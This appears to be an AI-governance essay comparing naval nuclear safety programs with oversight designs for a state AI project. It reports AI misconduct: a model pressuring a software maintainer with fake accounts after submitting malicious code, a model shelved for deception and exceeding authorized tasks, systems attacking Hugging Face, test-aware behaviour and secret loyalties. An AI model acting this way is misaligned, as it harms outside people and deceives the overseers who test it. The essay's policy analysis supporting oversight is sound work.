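*2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science* (Bowman, 2003) describes how the program protects its director from pressure. The director serves eight years, holds the rank of four-star admiral, and has authority in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. The job covers each reactor from design to disposal, so nobody can pass a problem to another agency. Important decisions need the agreement of all the relevant technical managers and the program manager. NASA also found that when nobody disagrees, managers have a duty to seek out objections.

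The Navy learned a similar lesson about the rest of the submarine after the *Thresher* sank during a deep dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The accident probably began with a leaking pipe joint, according to *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). The submarine had about 3,000 such joints. During its last overhaul, inspectors had checked 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, on the condition that the checks not delay the ship. They found 14 percent substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints on the whole submarine.

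The Navy created a certification program called SUBSAFE less than two months after the sinking. It covers only watertight integrity and the ability to recover from flooding. Workers must document each relevant repair, and without that evidence the Navy will not certify the submarine, however good the work was. Three separate offices share control:

- **The technical authority** sets the standards and decides whether to accept an exception.
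- **The program manager** is responsible for cost and schedule, and must meet those standards.
- **The safety office** audits the shipyards and other organizations that do the work.

Any of the three can halt certification until the others have resolved its concern.

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost only the *Scorpion*, in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Submarines were improving anyway, so a fairer baseline is 1946 to 1963, when the Navy lost three, including the *Thresher*. At that rate it would have lost about seven in the following 40 years. SUBSAFE probably accounts for much of the difference, though better designs and training would have prevented some losses too.

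Even this program weakened after years of success. Reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency and staff who had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy gave the safety office more independence, and it still makes staff listen every year to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

In these programs, competent people close to the work had a duty to raise problems and the power to stop the work. Public visibility does not replace these safeguards. NASA worked in public view and still lost the shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*. After the loss of *Columbia*, a House committee questioned both admirals about what NASA could learn from the Navy.

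### How private AI developers compare in 2026

Private developers can stop too. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

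OpenAI made this decision amid intense competition, which weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that only a state project could afford caution. The evidence is limited, though, because the company replaced the model with GPT-6.2 Astra in November and so lost only weeks. OpenAI's managers had also set the standard themselves and could have waived it, whereas a Navy program manager must persuade a separate technical authority to waive a SUBSAFE requirement.

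Outside scrutiny of the developers is growing. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six staff members of METR, the independent evaluator, access similar to its own employees'. OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four outside groups, including METR. The evaluators can publish their findings, although the companies can redact some information. These arrangements come close to SUBSAFE's audits, but the announced terms cover access and publication and don't give the evaluators power to halt a release.

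Government testers can also make mistakes. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a state body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. As at Hanford in 1949, officials had switched off safeguards for a test and the effects reached outsiders, though this time unintentionally.

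The institute published its investigation in October, and Anthropic published its own, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Other developers could learn from the incident within three months. A classified project might have shared the findings only with people who had clearance, leaving companies and the public exposed to similar behavior from other models.

Companies also keep secrets, and commercial pressure can make their staff hurry, but outsiders, including rivals, can test a model once it is on sale. A state project that kept its best model to itself would lose this check and have to rely on its own inspectors. The Soviet nuclear program shows the danger of inspectors who lack independence.

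### Which lessons survive the objection to nuclear analogies

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She points out that companies release AI models to millions of people, unlike nuclear weapons, and much of the harm could come from what those people do. This is a strong objection to using nuclear policy as a general guide to AI. It applies less to a secret state project, which might release nothing and would mainly endanger people through accidents, theft or its own use of the model.

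In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) criticizes historical analogies for consoling people, because the familiar stories end tolerably well. The accident record has the same bias. SUBSAFE followed a sinking, and remote control at Los Alamos followed two deaths, but both times people were left to write better rules. A state project could not learn this way if the first serious accident with a very powerful AI were irreversible.

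Bhardwaj sees more value in the nuclear comparison, arguing in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies could learn a lot from the nuclear industry. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, think governments should focus on governing AI at home before trying to build international frameworks. That makes a national project's internal rules more important than treaties, at least at first.

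The technical differences between these programs and AI development are large. Feynman's colleagues could calculate how much uranium was safe to store in one room, and the answer stayed the same from day to day, but nobody can calculate how much training makes a model dangerous. A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested, whereas a plutonium core behaves the same either way. SUBSAFE protects a submarine against one well-understood danger, while AI developers do not yet agree on a complete list of the dangers they face. The naval program developed 27 reactor designs in 55 years, about one every two years, so its engineers had far more time to learn from each design than AI researchers have between models.

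I therefore don't expect a state AI project to match the Navy's safety record by copying its procedures. Certification works only when engineers know what to certify, and a calculation like the one about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere requires a theory that AI researchers lack.

The lessons about people apply much better to AI because they do not depend on physics. Staff follow a safety rule more reliably if they know the reason for it, so a project should share its safety test results with everyone who trains or runs the model, even if it compartmentalizes other information. The operators at Chernobyl improvised and Slotin's colleagues stayed silent, which strengthens the case for deciding in advance what conditions require a pause. Whoever enforces the pause should be outside the chain of command that sets the schedule.

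Consolidation would make that last rule hard to follow. An independent authority needs experts who understand the work but do not belong to the project, and in 2026 many of those experts work for competing developers. If the government merged the developers, most of the people qualified to check the project would become part of it. The government could keep some of them in a separate office with its own budget, its own copy of the model and the power to halt training, but it would have to set up that office before the merger, while the experts still had somewhere else to work.

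## Secrecy and oversight of a state AI project

An independent safety office could halt a state project only if it knew what the project was doing. Congress, judges and the public would need the same knowledge but would have less access to it. A government could hide test results and model weights quite easily, but it would struggle to hide the data centers.

### What satellites can and cannot reveal

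AI data centers are easy to find because of the heat they produce. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* (November 2025), a standard rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid past the chips and release the heat outdoors through large chillers or cooling towers. Satellite images of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, show rows of this equipment beside the buildings.

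Analysts can estimate a site's computing power from this equipment, as Cottier and Bye did for Huawei's site at Horinger. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), a whole site typically uses about 1.3 times as much power as its computers. A site with enough cooling for 1.3 gigawatts would therefore have about 1 gigawatt for computers, enough to run almost 10,000 of the Blackwell racks, or roughly 700,000 chips. Analysts can check the estimate against permits and company statements, but it can still be far from the true figure, as the wide range for Horinger shows.

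Construction also involves too many people to keep secret, though a state AI project could hide what the site was for. About 3,000 people from several organizations worked at Abilene in July 2025. Epoch AI concludes that the usual comparison with the Manhattan Project is somewhat inapt, because a project on this scale would be much harder to hide. But the Manhattan Project's building sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford had tens of thousands of workers, and the Army mainly hid the purpose of those sites.

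Smaller sites are harder to track. The 13 American data centers that Epoch AI tracked in late 2025 held only about 15 percent of the AI compute delivered worldwide. Epoch AI warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. A government could spread 1.3 gigawatts over fifteen such sites, though it would need fast links between them to train a single model.

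Commandeering existing data centers would be easier to hide than building new ones, because seizing a site doesn't change how it looks in satellite images. Outsiders already often don't know who is using a finished data center, because cloud companies sometimes keep their deals with AI developers secret. A government could probably take a few percent of a cloud company's chips without outsiders noticing. If it took half, customers would lose service and the company would have to explain the missing revenue to investors.

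The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several tools for checking compliance with future AI agreements. Images can show that a country has a large cluster, but not what the country uses it for. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and seismometers can detect an underground bomb test. But Hastings-Woodhouse points out that inspectors at an AI data center would find no physical trace that distinguished permitted from forbidden computation. For example, a test of whether a model can attack a power grid may leave only a file.

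### Protecting the weights in one project or several

Model weights are small enough to steal. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. In an essay for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson find good arguments both for and against the idea that one guarded project would protect its weights better than several companies would.

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more money for security than any one company, and access to the government's best defenses. Suppose that each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one loses them is:

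1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent

A single project would be safer if its own risk were below 41 percent. That threshold is high, but spies would have only one target, and they would get a better model if they succeeded. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to attract more serious attacks, and to face them earlier, before its defenses were ready. A very large project might also have more people and buildings to guard than the separate companies had.

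Secrecy would also make a model harder to steal over the network, a benefit they do not discuss. A company that sends a billion users 10 kilobytes of text each per day sends out 10 terabytes daily. A thief who copied out a 2-terabyte model over a month would add less than 1 percent to that traffic. A secret project that served only 5,000 staff, at a megabyte each per day, could cap its outgoing data at 5 gigabytes a day, and a thief who used the entire allowance would need 400 days to copy the model. However, the cap would not stop an employee from carrying the model out on a drive, and a company could apply the same limit to models it had not released.

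Past leaks give little reason to assume that a government would keep model weights safe. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed bomb designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb in 1949 closely copied the one tested in New Mexico. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency, and other attackers soon used one of them to disrupt British hospitals. The second leak is probably the closer precedent because the tools were software, like model weights.

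The government could also protect several companies without merging them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, that companies may be unable to keep their weights from well-resourced states without government help. That is a good argument for government help, but such help doesn't require a single project. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that officials could supply strong security to every leading developer or require it by law.

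They conclude that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that spies would try harder, and are unsure which effect would be larger. They usefully distinguish most criminals and weaker states, which stronger defenses would keep out, from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. Centralization is therefore more likely to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to keep them from China.

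### How the Manhattan Project got its money

Congress controls federal spending, so officials running a secret program normally have to tell at least some legislators. Manhattan Project officials put this off for as long as they could, and until 1944 they used money Congress had voted for the Army under general headings such as speeding up production. When the costs outgrew these accounts, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues met three leaders of the House in February 1944 and told them the Army was building an atomic bomb. The leaders agreed to get the money through without questions. Four senior senators gave similar help in June. Most other members voted for the funding without knowing about the project, which would cost about $2 billion.

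Senator Harry Truman came close to discovering the Manhattan Project in 1943, when staff on his committee investigating waste in war contracts began asking about a huge plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned and asked him to leave it alone. Truman's committee had saved the government a great deal of money elsewhere, but in this case he agreed, relying on the word of an official he was supposed to be checking. He did not get a full briefing until April 25, 1945, thirteen days after he became president.

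Congress has since written rules for the most secret military programs. The Pentagon must report on them to the defense committees, but the defense secretary can waive the full report for an especially sensitive program and inform only eight people, the chair and senior opposition member of each committee. Stimson and his colleagues told seven people at those two meetings.

The cost of compute would make a large AI project harder to conceal. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, renting six million for a year would cost about $105 billion, roughly what the United States spent on all of its intelligence programs in fiscal year 2024. Many legislators would notice a sum of that size, but they could not tell from a budget whether the project's latest model had tried to deceive its testers.

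### An agency that regulated itself

After World War II, Congress gave control of nuclear weapons and research to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and required the AEC both to promote the industry and to regulate its safety. Any strict rule from its regulators could slow the growth that its other staff were trying to promote.

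One result was that the AEC withheld bad news about reactor safety. In 1964 it asked a government laboratory to update an earlier study of the damage a major reactor accident could cause. The researchers found that the damage could be far worse than first estimated, because reactors had become much larger. The AEC did not publish the results, and released the papers only in 1973, under pressure from critics using the freedom of information law. At public hearings in 1972, some government researchers also questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work as the AEC claimed.

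Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the regulation of civilian reactors, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons.

The split left the weapons plants outside the new regulator's authority. The agency that made the bombs kept judging the safety of its own factories until 1988, when Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 14 years after the civilian program came under independent oversight. The board is weaker than the civilian regulator because it can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy must answer but may refuse to follow.

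A state AI project would have the same conflict of interest as the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) from the start, since the government that wanted the model quickly would also decide whether it was safe. The AEC's critics could use public hearings and the work of outside scientists, but critics of a classified project would have fewer such opportunities.

### What judges may not see

People harmed by a secret program can sue, but the government may be able to withhold the evidence they need. The state secrets privilege lets it refuse to produce information in court if disclosure would endanger national security. The head of the responsible department must claim the privilege formally, and a judge decides whether the claim is reasonable.

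The Supreme Court set out these rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). An Air Force bomber had crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge. The Court sided with the Air Force, 6–3, without reading the report either. Half a century later, the daughter of one of the engineers found a declassified copy. It described an engine fire and missed maintenance but contained little about the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case and lost.

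In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), two contractors and the Navy disputed the cancellation of a stealth aircraft. The contractors said the Navy had failed to share what it knew about stealth technology, but proving this would have exposed secrets. The Supreme Court ruled that neither side could recover money from the other. A cloud company that accused a state project of breaking a secret contract might likewise be unable to recover money.

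The privilege would matter much more in a lawsuit by people whom the project's model had harmed than in one over the seizure itself. Those people would need the model's test results and incident records. Data center owners challenging the seizure could argue from statutes and the Constitution, which anyone can read, as the steel companies did when they won in 1952.

### The outside scrutiny of 2026

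Private developers have no single strong overseer, but several outside groups now see parts of their work. Six METR staff members at Anthropic have the deepest access. The company gave them equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. When the company redacts something, METR has the right to disclose the redaction and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

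According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company does not publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Independent evaluators read this information on the public's behalf and report their conclusions. Anthropic says they should hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

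METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show why the public needs an outside reviewer to read the private versions. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reviewing the February report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public text.

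OpenAI's program is more restricted. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, after the company's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the four assessors two months later. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating.

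Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

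Governments add some scrutiny. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic risks. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI.

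Classification would affect each of these differently.

| Scrutiny in 2026 | Likely effect of moving the work into a classified federal project |
|---|---|
| METR's staff at Anthropic | Evaluators would need security clearances, and officials would decide what they could publish |
| OpenAI's four assessors | The same, and the government could end the agreements |
| Published safety reports | Reports would go to officials and perhaps a few legislators |
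| California's law | The state cannot directly regulate a federal agency, though parts of the law might still reach a contractor |
| Federal Trade Commission investigations | The commission polices businesses, so a project that sold nothing would give it little to investigate |

The loss of outside testing would depend on how much of the industry the government absorbed. If companies kept selling older models, outsiders could still test those, but not the newest and most capable ones.

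### What officials could force into the open

A state project could also reveal more to its overseers than companies do now. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A project with no domestic rivals would have less reason to withhold such information from American evaluators. Officials could give a cleared team every training record, test result and internal message, including the messages that OpenAI's assessors cannot read. They could compare methods across developers that currently keep their work secret from one another.

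That is a real advantage for the few people with clearance, but it would help everyone else much less. The project would be guarding its secrets from foreign spies instead of commercial rivals, and governments usually protect military secrets more strictly than companies protect commercial ones. The public might not see the evidence or the conclusions drawn from it.

The government can obtain the information without seizing anything. The Defense Production Act already lets it demand records from companies. Congress could also require companies to show evaluators whatever they now redact, while the evaluators continued to publish their conclusions, so the public would lose none of the information it gets now.

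A classified project could easily copy one feature of the 2026 agreements. Apollo Research insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Evaluators of a secret project could publish one page each quarter saying whether they received the access they asked for, whether officials removed anything important, and whether they objected to any decision. The page need not reveal anything about the model, and if it stopped appearing, Congress would know to ask why.

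### Concentrated power and the risk of a coup

Hadshar and Davidson, writing for Forethought, object to a single project mainly because of the power it would give to a few people. They argue that merging the developers would put their chips and staff under one leadership and remove the rivals who have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. A monopoly could also keep its best systems for itself, whereas competing companies sell theirs because they need customers. Because a president's time is limited, a single project would also work more closely with the president than five companies could.

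These changes would make a coup easier. People who want to seize power illegally normally need many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. A leader with exclusive use of very capable AI might need far fewer. Hadshar and Davidson are especially worried about secret loyalties, where someone trains an AI to serve one person or group while it appears to serve everyone. Outside experts might catch this in a model on public sale, but in a secret project the people best placed to find it could be the ones who put it there.

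Supporters of a state project reply, as Aschenbrenner does, that company executives would otherwise hold this power. Hadshar and Davidson accept part of this. They say that the harm from centralizing depends on how concentrated power would become anyway, and that careful design could reduce it. They suggest several limits:

- **A narrow job.** The project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to its best with many companies, which would adapt and sell them.
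- **Restricted rights.** The law could forbid the project to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians.
- **Distance from the government.** The project would have limited ties to the White House, and would publish its assessments of what its AI can do and how risky it is.

For a competitive industry, they propose making the leading developer sell the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grows 16-fold a year, a tenfold gap is worth about ten months:

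log(10) ÷ log(16) = 0.83 years

The same rule could apply to a state project. Outside experts would still understand the technology after ten months, but that may be long enough to matter if AI is improving itself rapidly.

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such limits would hold. A company in a competitive market must sell its best models to survive, while a state project would sell them only because of a policy, which a later government could drop. They have seen no convincing plan for stopping a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

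Recent events support their doubts. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate the inspectors. A president who wanted to abuse a state AI project would probably begin by removing the people who could report it. Written safeguards would still slow such a president down and leave evidence for Congress, but several independent developers would be harder to remove than inspectors general.

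### Seven safety features for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how the government could centralize AI development less dangerously, without taking a position on whether it should. The proposal's seven features drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The paper does not report how many experts took part or connect any recommendation to an interview. It supports the features with arguments and with precedents from other dangerous industries.

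| Feature | Purpose | Would it need an act of Congress? |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Get warnings to the people in charge | Only for stronger whistleblower protection |
| Pause protocols | Stop training or use of a dangerous model | No |
| Board oversight | Let outside experts block major steps | Yes |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Check safety work and estimate the danger | Only for an auditor with independent legal powers |
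| Geopolitics division | Track rivals and prepare for crises | No |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check compliance with treaties | Not for authority, but Congress would have to fund it |
| Automated research plan | Limit how far AI speeds up the project | No |

**Information escalation** would follow the example of CRITIC, which carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision would have a separate channel, modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews technical objections. A representative could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous. Current law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for an AI risk that experts dispute.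 Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

**Pause protocols** would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. The staff member would need only one other person to carry out the order. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have an hour to justify the halt in writing. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and finally from the board. The president could also order a halt.

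Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that giving everyone this power invites mistakes and even sabotage. If each of 500 people mistakenly halted the project for an hour every year, it would lose about 21 days. That is a considerable delay in a race, but much shorter than the three months that Aschenbrenner thinks a project with a good lead could spare for a pause.

The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints, including before training, before its own staff used a new model, and before the model got access to more systems. At each one, the technical team must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Nuclear regulators, for example, ask reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make such a case for an AI much more capable than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a project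 following this rule would have to pause.

The board would decide by supermajority whether the safety case at each of these checkpoints was good enough. Most of its members would be civilians with technical expertise. The appointment process would be modeled on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. Unlike that board, this one could block a step it judged unsafe. It would rule only on technical safety and leave strategy to elected officials, though Hastings-Woodhouse admits that fear of a rival could influence how much risk its members accepted.

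Only Congress could give the board lasting authority over a president's project. An executive order could create a similar body, but a later order could abolish it, as happened to the Biden administration's reporting rules for AI developers. Even a statute might not fully protect the board's members, because the Supreme Court has, since 2020, widened the president's power to dismiss the leaders of independent agencies.

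Auditors would test whether the safety methods worked, and a separate team would estimate the probability of disaster at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the second team to have no part in managing the risk, so that it is not tempted to lower its estimates. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, favored a clear distinction between assessing and managing risk but did not recommend separating the staff, fearing that they would stop talking to each other. The auditors could work under a special inspector general like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue.

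**The geopolitics division** would estimate China's progress in AI. It would be separate from the people building the AI, because they might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. It would also prepare contingency plans for the theft of model weights, a threat of war, a Chinese breakthrough, an American pause and an attempted coup inside the project.

The verification project could sit in an Energy Department laboratory and hire people with lower clearances, because it would never handle the model. It would develop chips whose past use could be verified or that could block forbidden work. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months. Rivals have cooperated on verification tools before, as in 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to measure each other's nuclear explosions.

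The automated research plan would set a hard limit on how much AI could speed up the work. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it. A team of 100 reviewers would then have to grow to 3,000 or hand most of the checking to other AI systems.

The seven features mainly address accidents and loss of control. Apart from the plan in case of an internal coup, Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside the proposal's scope. The board and the auditors would still help limit it, because they would give people outside the chain of command a legal right to see what the project was doing. But a president would need Congress most for these features, and a president in a hurry could start the project without them.
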